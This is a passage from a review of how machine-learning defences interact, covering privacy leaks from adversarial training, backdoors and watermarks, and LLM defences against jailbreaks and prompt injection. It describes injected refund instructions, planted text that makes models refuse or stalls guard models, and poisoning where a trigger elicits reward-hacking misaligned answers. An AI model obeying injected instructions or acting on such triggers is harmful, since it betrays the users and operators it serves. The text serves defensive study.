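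How worrying an attack with 76% accuracy is depends partly on how likely its targets were to be in the training set to begin with. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are in the training set, and that the attack is equally accurate for members and non-members. It would correctly flag 76 members but also flag 2,376 non-members, so only about 3% of those flagged would be members. But if an attacker already thought there was an even chance that a particular person was in the data, a flag would raise that chance to 76%. Average accuracy also hides differences between records. A more elaborate attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR10 model was right for 91% of images in one class and 69% in another.

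### Reducing the leak

If the leak comes from robustness that does not extend beyond the training set, better generalisation should reduce it. Song and colleagues tested this with a penalty that makes the model's internal outputs for altered images resemble those for unaltered ones. On Yale Face, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered the privacy attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. The attack was still more accurate than on the undefended model, where it reached 55.9%.

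On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty cut attack accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5% and raised robust accuracy from 68.1% to 78.7%, but it lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.9% to 87.0%. Another defence makes the model output less extreme confidence values without changing its answers. This also made the threshold attack less successful.

Song and colleagues leave open whether privacy and robustness must conflict to some degree. They see no direct tension between the two goals, but every robust training method they tried tended to increase the influence of individual records on the model. The gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data gives developers a useful warning sign of privacy risk and is easy to measure.

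### Does adversarial training help or hinder backdoors?

The evidence on backdoors is less consistent. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites Weng and colleagues (2020) and several later studies for the observation that models made robust to some evasion attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

A plausible mechanism is that training against faint noise pushes a model towards strong, consistent features, as in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task. A bright patch in the corner of every poisoned image is such a feature, and it always appears with the label the attacker chose. If the patch is a bigger change than any used in adversarial training, that training does nothing to make the model ignore it.

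Yet adversarial training can block a backdoor almost completely. In an experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), when 5% of the training data was poisoned, the trigger always worked on an ordinary model and never on an adversarially trained one. At the heaviest level of poisoning, the trigger worked only 5% of the time on the adversarially trained model. That model misclassified 33% of its training examples but only 6% of the test examples, which suggests that it had largely failed to fit the poisoned labels.

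These findings are compatible if the result depends on how the trigger compares with the alterations used in training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found this dependence in experiments with several kinds and sizes of alteration. Training on spatial alterations, which move pixels instead of changing their values, gave notable resistance to the common backdoors that use a patch. The paper also proposes a hybrid training strategy and reports that it gave satisfactory resistance to several types of backdoor. As with evasion, a developer's report that a model has had "adversarial training" is not enough to predict what else the model resists.

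A model can also have a natural backdoor, a trigger that works even though nobody planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines five adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. In those trained against small alterations, one search method consistently found natural backdoors that worked more than 70% of the time. In the classifier trained against the largest alterations, the trigger had to be so big that it no longer counted as a valid attack. For another type of natural backdoor, the success rate fell to 20% in one of the classifiers. Adversarial training therefore helped somewhat, but it considerably reduced accuracy.

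### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Song and colleagues' explanation covers one kind of defence and one kind of attack. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024), in another review with the short title *SoK*, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie side effects in general. Overfitting concerns the whole dataset, while memorisation concerns a single record:

overfitting = accuracy on training data − accuracy on test data

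memorisation of record i = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

Here P is a probability over repeated training runs. A model can memorise without overfitting. For example, it might classify 95% of both training and test images correctly, but get one odd photograph right only because that photograph was in the training set.

The conjecture helps explain a side effect of defending against poisoning by deleting unusual records and retraining. The deleted records were the most exposed to membership inference, but the retrained model memorises other records in their place, and those become more exposed than before.

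Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. This reduces memorisation, which makes membership inference harder. However, studies in the review found that it can also leave training records closer to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, so a smaller alteration is enough to evade the model. Other work found that differentially private models can be robust with the right training settings.

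Duddu, Szyller and Asokan turn the conjecture into a four-step guideline:

1. List the factors that are linked to both the defence and the attack, such as the size of the training set.
2. For each factor, compare the directions of the two links. If they match, predict that the defence raises the risk. If they are opposite, predict that it lowers the risk.
3. If the factors disagree, follow the dominant one, which takes expert knowledge to identify.
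4. Test whether the remaining factors change the result.

The next table applies the first two steps to adversarial training and membership inference.

| Factor | Link to adversarial training | Link to membership inference | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | Defence works better | Attack works worse | Lower |
| More rare classes | Defence works worse | Attack works better | Lower |
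| More reliance on features that stay valid in new data | Defence increases this | Attack works worse | Lower |
| Greater distance from training records to the decision boundary | Defence increases this | Attack works worse | Lower |
| Greater difference in behaviour between training records and others | Defence increases this | Attack works better | Higher |
| Larger model | Defence works better | Attack works better | Higher |

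Four factors suggest a lower risk and two a higher one, so a majority vote would contradict most of Song and colleagues' results. In the third step, an expert would treat differences in the model's behaviour as the dominant factor, because inference attacks mainly exploit them, and would predict a higher risk, which matches most of the results. But the evidence that adversarial training increases these differences comes from Song and colleagues' own experiments, so the match shows only that the guideline can fit a known result, not that it can predict a new one.

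### Two new predictions

The *SoK* review lists 14 pairs of defences and risks that nobody had studied. It tests two of them, chosen because convenient software was already available for both the defence and the risk.

The first prediction was that training a model to treat demographic groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs, because outputs for different groups would be more alike and give the attacker less information. On census data with ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, but the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. The guideline also implied that the effect would fade with more attributes, and with 20 or 30 the fairer model gave no significant protection.

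The second prediction was that explanations of a model's answers would leak facts about its training data as a whole. The attacker tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. With 15 attributes per person, attacks on three types of explanation were right 81%, 79% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 attributes, the figures were 50%, 60% and 57%. This confirms that explanations can leak such facts, but a comparison with guessing does not show how much they add to what the model's ordinary answers already reveal.

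Two successes are encouraging but too few to show how often the guideline is right. The guideline also cannot reliably predict whether adversarial training helps poisoning attacks, including backdoors, because the two shared factors, rare classes and model size, suggest opposite effects and neither dominates. According to the review, Wen and colleagues poisoned adversarially trained models by tampering with the stable features these models rely on, which fits the mechanism suggested above for backdoors.

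### When two defences conflict

A team that installs several defences needs to know whether they will still work together, as well as whether any of them makes another attack easier. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) defines two possible outcomes for a pair of defences.

The defences conflict if the later one removes a weakness that the earlier one depends on, or overwrites the earlier one's changes. They align if neither affects the risk that the other addresses, if the earlier one makes the later one more effective, or if one already provides the other's protection.

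The interaction between watermarking and adversarial training is an example. A watermark is a backdoor used legitimately, to help a model's owner recognise stolen copies. The owner adds unusual images with chosen labels to the training data, and later checks whether a suspect model gives those labels. One might expect adversarial training to suppress the watermark.

Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, found instead that watermarking reduced robust accuracy. They trained models with 100 watermark images from an unrelated dataset and counted a fall of more than ten percentage points in robust accuracy as a conflict.

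| Dataset | Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | Robust accuracy with a watermark added | Watermark accuracy with both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69% | 51% | 99% |
| CIFAR10 | 82% | 65% | 97% |

The watermark survived almost perfectly, while robust accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points on two of the three datasets. Szyller and Asokan suggest that the network represents the watermark images much like ordinary ones, so their random labels create wrong answers close to normal inputs, and an evasion attack needs a smaller change to the input to succeed. When they applied adversarial training to the ordinary images alone and trained on the watermark separately, robust accuracy on CIFAR10 rose only from 65% to 69%.

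The size of these losses is uncertain because the attack in Szyller and Asokan's test may have been too weak to show how fragile the models were. Their 82% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 is far above the 47% that Song and colleagues measured, even though Song and colleagues used a larger network and allowed the attacker smaller alterations.

Another watermark, "radioactive data", had the opposite problem. It slightly alters the images in a dataset, so that a model trained on them has a lower error on the marked images than on the originals. Adversarial training reduced this difference from 0.202 to 0.003 on CIFAR10 and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. That makes sense because the marks resemble the small alterations that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore.

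Dataset inference, by contrast, was compatible with adversarial training. It identifies a stolen model by checking how the model behaves around the owner's training records, and requires no change to training. It still reliably recognised copies of adversarially trained models. But Szyller and Asokan warn that it can falsely accuse someone who trained a model independently on similar data.

### The Def\Con rule

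Testing every combination of defences would be expensive, so Duddu and colleagues propose a rule called Def\Con that predicts conflicts from a few facts about each defence. Developers can apply defences before training (by changing the data), during training, or afterwards. For a pair of defences, the rule asks:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. Otherwise, go to question 3.
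2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict alignment.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of a weakness, as a watermark uses a backdoor? If not, predict alignment. If so, go to question 4.
4. Does the later defence reduce that weakness, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict alignment.

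A backdoor watermark is added to the data before training, while adversarial training happens during it, so the rule skips to question 3. The watermark uses a backdoor. Duddu and colleagues answer "yes" to question 4 because they think adversarial training weakens backdoors, so the rule predicts that the two defences will conflict.

Szyller and Asokan found a conflict, so the prediction counts as correct. But the reasoning behind it is wrong, because the conflict weakened the adversarial training rather than the watermark. A team that trusted the rule's reasoning would check its watermark, find it intact and overlook the loss of robustness. The answer to question 4 is also doubtful in general, because the evidence on adversarial training and backdoors is conflicting.

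### How well the rule predicts conflicts

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a naive rule, which predicts that two defences will work together only if they act at different stages. They scored both by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of effective pairs identified + share of conflicting pairs identified)

The first test used eight pairs with published results. For the second, the team ran its own experiments on 30 new pairs, using Fashion-MNIST and a collection of face photographs. The team counted a pair as a conflict if either defence did worse than it would alone on either dataset.

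| Rule and test | Effective pairs identified | Conflicts identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def\Con, 8 known pairs | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| Naive rule, 8 known pairs | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| Def\Con, 30 new pairs | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| Def\Con, 30 new pairs after tuning | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |
| Naive rule, 30 new pairs | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

The headline figure of 86% depends on a later adjustment. Duddu and colleagues changed the settings of the conflicting defences to see whether the conflicts would disappear. One conflict that the rule had failed to predict did disappear, so the rule's error became a correct prediction.

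The naive rule is a weak baseline. Always answering "no conflict" would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is higher than the naive rule's score in both tests. The eight known pairs are also an easy test for Def\Con, because its designers refined it using the earlier research that the pairs came from.

The 30 new pairs are better evidence, but the five conflicts that Def\Con identified among them all involve applying a watermark that works like a backdoor before a defence that removes backdoors. In two of the five, the watermark and the backdoor in the test were even the same kind of white patch. The rule correctly predicts that removing one removes the other, but few engineers would need it to predict this.

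One of the conflicts Def\Con failed to predict occurs when adversarial training is followed by pruning, which deletes parts of a network to remove a backdoor. On the face photographs, pruning removed the backdoor but cut robust accuracy from 37% to zero. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 77% to 46%, and the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. Def\Con predicted that the two defences would be compatible because adversarial training does not use a weakness. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same parameters support both the backdoor and the robustness, and no setting they tried removed the conflict.

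The other lasting miss came from using dataset inference after a fairness defence, when it could no longer identify a stolen model. The fairness training had probably moved the decision boundary that dataset inference depends on. Both misses suggest that a later defence can fail, or do damage, for reasons the rule's four questions don't cover.

### What the tests leave out

Duddu and colleagues excluded ten pairs in which both defences act during training, so they did not test Def\Con's prediction that all ten conflict. One pair is adversarial training with differential privacy, an obvious combination for a developer worried about the leak that Song and colleagues found. Earlier researchers have combined these two by modifying the training procedure, but Def\Con covers only existing defences used without modification.

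The tests also covered only image classifiers. When the team tried to extend them to census records, only four of its 11 defences could be used, giving two valid pairs, both of which matched the rule's predictions. Five combinations of three defences also worked as predicted, but the team chose them from pairs that had already worked, so they give little idea of how often the rule would fail on larger sets.

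Def\Con indicates whether defences conflict but doesn't estimate how much protection a team would lose. Some of the pairs it counts as conflicts still protect better than no defence. More importantly, it considers only the risks that the chosen defences address. If the online shop added adversarial training and a watermark to the classifier that checks photographs of damaged goods, Def\Con would flag a conflict between the two, but not that the customers' photographs had become easier to identify as training data.

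For that, the shop would need the overfitting and memorisation guideline or, better, a direct test. It can use the guideline to choose which attacks to try first. At a minimum, it could run the same membership inference, backdoor and evasion attacks on the model before and after adding each defence, because the side effects in these studies varied so much with the dataset and settings.

### Privacy, resistance to poisoning and cost

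Adding a third requirement, such as using little computing power, makes the choice harder. This is clearest when several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Suppose 100 hospitals each send a server an update, which for simplicity is a single number between −1 and 1, and the server averages them. If ten dishonest hospitals each send 10 instead, they shift the average by about 1. A server that can see the individual updates will easily spot the false ones.

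Now suppose the hospitals don't trust the server with their patients' information, so each adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to its update. An update of 10 is no longer unusual, so the server cannot reliably tell a poisoned update from a noisy one. Encryption can instead let the server compute the total without seeing any individual update, but the server then needs a way to check that each hidden number is within the permitted range. Cryptography can provide such checks, though they require extra computation and communication.

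This is a strong argument against expecting all three properties without a trade-off, but it relies on the demanding assumptions that the server and some of the hospitals are untrustworthy. If the hospitals trust the server, it can limit every update to the range from −1 to 1 and then add noise once, to the total. The ten dishonest hospitals can then shift the average by at most 0.2. If the noise added to the total has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, compared with 1 when every hospital adds its own.

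Even with a trusted server, adding noise does not reliably defend against poisoning. The *SoK* review describes early studies in which differential privacy reduced the effect of poisoned records, and later work that traced the improvement to particular training settings, such as the amount of noise. A team that relies on noise for both privacy and protection against poisoning should therefore test it against both kinds of attack at the settings it will use.

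## Defences for language models that raise other risks

Defences for language models have side effects like those for image classifiers. Training a model to be safer can make it less private or less fair, and even adding harmless training data can create a backdoor. Language models are also harder to defend in one respect, because two attacks can arrive in the same email and require opposite responses.

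### Why one response does not suit both attacks

A developer wants the model to refuse a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and a refusal stops the attack but leaves them without the document summary or order lookup they asked for. Ideally, the model would ignore the planted text and finish the task.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in the harm they cause. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that jailbreaks usually seek content that is harmful to the public, while injections target particular users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files. Injected text can therefore look innocent. A filter for dangerous material would not catch "Please send the refund to the account below". *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes prompt injection as confusion over what counts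 as an instruction, not merely a problem of harmful text.

Attackers can exploit a model's tendency to refuse. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant forbidden-looking text in documents that a model retrieves, so that the model refuses legitimate questions. This attack is likely to be easier against models that more readily refuse anything suspicious.

### Defences for the shop's assistant

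The table predicts, from how each defence works, what it would do for the online shop.

| Defence | Prankster's jailbreak | Fraudster's injected instructions | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for offensive or dangerous text | Helps | Barely helps, because a refund request looks harmless | Planted text could make the assistant turn away honest customers |
| Repeating the customer's request after each attachment | No help, because the request is the attack | Helps if the instructions are in someone else's attachment | Could reinforce a jailbreak |
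| Ranking instructions by who wrote them | Helps | Helps | Slightly less useful answers |
| Second model that checks each message | Helps | Helps if it has the shop's refund rules | Attackers could stall it |
| Login before the assistant opens an order | No effect | Helps even if the assistant obeys the instructions | An extra step for customers |

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, also found that different defences stop different attacks, using small programs that imitate chatbots. A filter for known jailbreak phrases removed all 12 signs of successful jailbreaking but left all six signs that outsiders could reach the program's tools. Those six disappeared only in a version that also required a login to use the tools. When a language model reworded the attacks, the share of jailbreaks the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points. Maiorano built the weaknesses into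 these programs, so the test illustrates how the defences differ but does not show how well such filters protect real systems.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five lightweight defences on small open models. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with elaborate reasoning consistently got past them. A guard that reasons about each message might do better, but attackers can exploit that reasoning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that kept such guards reasoning at length, which slowed some systems by a factor of up to 148.

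### Training against both attacks at once

Some defences reduce both risks. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" ranks the text a model receives by source, with the model's provider first, then the application's developer, then the user, and finally tools such as a web search. The model should follow an instruction only if it is compatible with everything ranked above it. If the shop's instructions forbid refunds to new accounts, an email demanding a refund for a new account should fail, no matter who wrote it.

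Read literally, this rule has a gap. If the shop never prohibited copying replies to other addresses, an attachment that asks the assistant to do so doesn't conflict with any instruction, so the shop still has to state the limits that matter.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking. During training, an attacking model without safeguards wrote messages that conflicted with higher-ranked instructions, tried them on GPT-5-Mini and revised them based on the results. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

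| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Injections resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Score on CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

One method could improve both kinds of resistance because both attacks rely on lower-ranked text overriding higher-ranked text. But the perfect score was measured on a fixed set of injections. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to attack the finished system on the hierarchy tasks, the attacking model's success rate gradually rose.

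They also found some extra safeguards that had helped the original model but made the hardened one less robust. Having a second copy of the model check the answers still helped against people who could adapt their attacks, cutting their success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. A team that hardens its model should therefore retest the safeguards around it.

### How reducing one risk changes others

The success of *IH-Challenge* does not show that safety training leaves privacy and fairness unharmed, because these are separate from obeying the right instruction. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested for such harm in 32 defended models. They made 18 by applying six defences to each of three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The defences' developers had released the other 14, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters.

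All the defences changed the model itself, for example by training it on preferred and rejected answers, making it "unlearn" material, or editing the components responsible for a bias. The study excluded separate filters. It measured nine risks:

- **Safety:** producing toxic text, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones.
- **Fairness:** failing to recognise stereotypes, agreeing with them, and answering questions based on them.
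- **Privacy:** judging privacy differently from people, answering requests for private information, and revealing email addresses from training data.

For each defence, Meng and colleagues ignored the category it was meant to improve and measured the six risks in the other two:

relative change = (risk after − risk before) / risk before × 100%

The team excluded comparisons in which both the starting risk and the change were tiny. Of the 166 that remained, 83 showed a statistically significant increase in risk, 45 a significant decrease and 38 no clear change. In the team's own 18 models, fairness defences raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times. Safety defences raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times. Privacy defences were almost evenly split.

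The next table gives some of the larger changes as absolute rates.

| Model and defence | Risk affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, NPO unlearning for privacy | Complying with harmful requests | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, differential privacy | Complying with harmful requests | 72.8% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, task-vector editing for fairness | Answering requests for private information | 46.2% | 77.7% |
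| Gemma 2 2B, Safe Unlearning for safety | Answering requests for private information | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Safe Unlearning for safety | Revealing email addresses | 33.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO preference training for safety | Answering requests for private information | 46.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, DPO preference training for safety | Agreeing with stereotypes | 75.0% | 29.1% |

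The increase in leakage appeared only with prompts designed to extract memorised email addresses. The safety-trained Mistral model answered none of the direct requests for private information, either before or after the defence, so a team that tested only direct requests would have missed the increase.

### Are the effects large enough to change a decision?

Two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, met the study's privacy target, but Llama 3.2 1B complied with 13 more harmful requests in every hundred after NPO. RMU reduced compliance slightly, to 34.0%. A team choosing between the two for that model would have good reason to prefer RMU, or to add a safety filter if it used NPO.

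Other increases in risk look alarming in relative terms but are small in absolute terms. One defence doubled Gemma's rate of answering stereotyped questions from 0.2% to 0.4%, a change so small that Meng and colleagues left it out of their totals. Another raised Gemma's toxicity score by 13.5%, from 0.187 to 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither increase would normally determine whether to deploy a model.

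Statistical significance is also weaker evidence here than it may seem. The team ran each test five times with different random choices during text generation. Repeating the tests this way shows whether a particular defended model differs from the original, but not whether training it again would have the same side effect.

To see whether any further training would raise the same risks, Meng and colleagues trained models on school mathematics instead of a defence. The risk fell in two of four cases and rose by 10% and 20% in the other two, compared with rises of 36% and 56% for the defences. The defences therefore seem to raise the risk themselves, though ordinary training might explain part of the increase.

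The effects varied in size and even direction from model to model, and the models tested are much smaller and less capable than today's leading ones, so the results are a poor basis for predicting how much a new safety defence will change privacy or fairness. They do justify testing both before releasing a model with such a defence.

### A possible mechanism inside the model

Memorisation may explain some side effects. Another possible cause is neurons, small units inside the network, that influence two risks in opposite directions. Meng and colleagues looked for such neurons in seven selected cases. They ranked neurons by their effect on words that signal a risk, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request, then raised and lowered the activity of each neuron that ranked highly for both risks. In each case, they found between 30 and 185 neurons for which more activity reduced one risk and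 increased the other.

In the five cases where a defence raised another risk, the team reset these neurons to their original activity. This reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase in the warning signal. Resetting an equal number of similar neurons elsewhere in the same layers had almost no effect.

The researchers then repeated the defence training while keeping the parameters of the conflicting neurons fixed. For Llama 3.2 1B with NPO, compliance with harmful requests rose from 37.1% to 41.9%, compared with 50.2% after normal defence training. In each of the five cases, freezing the neurons offset at least 35% of the increase, and the defences still met their targets. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the conflict. However, freezing them is a laborious remedy, because the team had to identify a separate set of neurons for each pair of risks.

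### When a new defence weakens an old one

Developers often add defences one at a time, as new problems appear. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of safety, privacy and fairness defences, one after the other, to six models. In 57 of 144 combinations, the later defence achieved its aim but weakened the earlier protection. The count includes very small losses, and each result comes from a single training run.

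The most consistent conflict came from a form of adversarial training that makes small numerical changes to the model's inputs. Applying it for safety after a fairness defence reversed 19% to 72% of the fairness improvement in all 12 combinations.

The order in which defences were applied also mattered. On Llama 3.2 1B, RMU reversed 31% of the safety improvement from earlier DPO training, but applying DPO after RMU slightly improved privacy. The researchers reduced such losses in six selected conflicts by penalising internal changes to the model that opposed the earlier defence.

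### Combining filters against jailbreaks

Filters outside the model avoid some of these conflicts because they leave its parameters alone. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 such defences at three stages: checking the request, modifying it, and checking the answer. They selected combinations in four steps:

1. Group 19 attacks by method, give every attack in a group the same number of queries, and choose effective attacks to represent the groups. Five remained.
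2. Measure how each defence, and each combination within a stage, affects answers to ordinary questions. Keep those that preserve usefulness best.
3. Test these against the five attacks, and choose configurations for each stage that favour security, usefulness or low memory use.
4. Combine the chosen configurations across stages, repeat the tests and measure the delay.

They counted a harmful goal as achieved if any attempt within the query limit succeeded, which is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying. The table compares the strongest single defence with the three combinations they recommend.

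| Defences | Average fall in attack success rate | Change in usefulness | Parameters in added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, checking requests | 79.9% | −9.6% | 7 billion | not reported |
| WildGuard and PromptGuard, checking requests | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | none measurable |
| Two models checking requests and two checking answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
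| Two checking requests, one step modifying them, three checking answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |

Combining defences clearly helped. Adding PromptGuard, a tiny model, to WildGuard improved protection with almost no extra overhead. But several filters used together do not fail independently. The two request checkers in the third row cut attack success by 82.3%, and the two answer checkers by 83.7%. If their failures were unrelated, using both pairs would leave roughly 3% of the original attack success. The actual figure was 5.4%, which suggests that some attacks tend to get past both pairs.

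The side effects also depend on the kind of defence. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that simple rule-based defences can preserve a model's reasoning far better than elaborate defences that make the model reflect on its answers.

Luo and Han measured the protection on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then checked it on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The three combinations still reduced attack success by 84.8% to 100%. The two larger ones also rejected 7% to 8% of harmless requests written to resemble dangerous ones, compared with 1.2% for WildGuard and PromptGuard.

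Luo and Han chose the attacks by their success against undefended models, so they may have missed some that exploit a particular filter. They also tested only users who type a harmful request in a single message. The results are therefore relevant to the shop's prankster, but don't show whether the same filters would stop the fraudster's polite request for someone else's refund.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

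Diluting suspected poisoning with clean examples gives developers little protection, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed in experiments by Souly and colleagues. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that dilution can even make the poisoning problem worse.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself even through unrelated data. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

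Longer training did not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings, including a small image classifier.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
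| Obsolete bird names | The name Michael | Writing as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | An instruction to pass the grading script | Giving misaligned answers, such as harmful advice | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled handwritten digits | A white patch | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating example is awkward for developers because the trigger was itself a safety measure. In "inoculation prompting", a developer requests bad behaviour during training so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and behaves well when the request is absent. The model behaved normally under an ordinary instruction, but adding clean examples made it behave worse when given the inoculation instruction.

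Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can attribute the hidden trait to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean lists have the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their simplified model gives the strength of the backdoor, L, as a fraction of the original trait:

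L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity of their tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers use illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples added. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

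The experimental results broadly match the formula. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers eliminated the German responses, as did removing the names from the data. The backdoor also needed about 500 poisoned lists, regardless of how many clean lists were in the data. But the formula does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues also have not tested large models or the initial stage of training, so it is unclear how common the effect is in practice.

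The shop would be at risk if a fraud ring's emails all contained the same unusual phrase. A model trained on those emails together with the shop's ordinary correspondence, which lacks the phrase, could learn to treat the phrase as a trigger. A test model trained only on the suspicious emails might seem harmless, so the shop should test a model trained on the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify where examples came from, such as distinctive templates, before combining data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

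## How defences compete for usefulness, attention and money

Defences that do not interfere with one another still compete, because they all draw on the same limited allowance of errors, delay, computing and staff time.

### How false positives add up

Suppose the online shop passes each message through five filters. Each wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent. A request gets through only if every filter accepts it, so for n filters with a false positive rate of f:

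combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Five filters together block 4.9% of legitimate requests, or about 245 of the shop's 5,000 a day. If the shop can tolerate blocking at most 2%, it can use only two filters, because two block 1.99% and three block 2.97%.

The shop could keep all five filters by making them less strict, so that each had a false positive rate of about 0.4%. But a less strict filter usually misses more attacks. Adding a jailbreak filter can therefore weaken protection against prompt injection, even though neither filter interferes with how the other works.

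Real filters are rarely independent. Several might block the same angry email because it contains the word "fraud". The table shows how this overlap changes the result for filters that each block 1% of legitimate requests.

| Overlap between the filters' mistakes | Blocked by five filters | Filters that fit within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 2 |
| Only what chance produces (independent filters) | 4.9% | 2 |
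| Half of each filter's mistakes common to all, the rest independent | 3.0% | 3 |
| Complete | 1.0% | All 5 |

When filters overlap, combining them blocks fewer additional legitimate requests, but it often stops fewer additional attacks too. Filters that react to the same words tend to miss the same attacks, which would explain why Luo and Han's combined filters stopped fewer jailbreaks than independent filters would have. A team should therefore test the whole combination on both attacks and legitimate traffic, instead of calculating its performance from separate tests of each filter.

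### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks, and a filter catches 95% of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 336 hours. The same filter would look excellent in a laboratory test where half the requests were attacks, because 99% of its alarms would be genuine.

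For half of the alarms in the million requests to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Even confirming a rate that low is difficult. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that stops users of web applications from reaching data or functions they aren't permitted to use. In one test it blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, but with 95% confidence that result only rules out false positive rates above 0.22%, and a rate of 0.22% would still mean 2,200 false alarms per million requests. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take at least 30,000 legitimate requests with none blocked.

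One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two filters both flag a request. If the filters are independent and each performs like the one above, this raises alarms on 90 of the 100 attacks and only about 100 legitimate requests. Overlap between the filters' mistakes is harmful here, because a second filter that flags the same legitimate requests as the first removes no false alarms.

The second check can be slow and expensive if it runs on only a small share of requests. *BACGUARD* splits the work in a similar way, with fixed rules making 88% to 90% of decisions and a language model making the rest. In one application, the model caught a leak in the program's response that the rules had missed.

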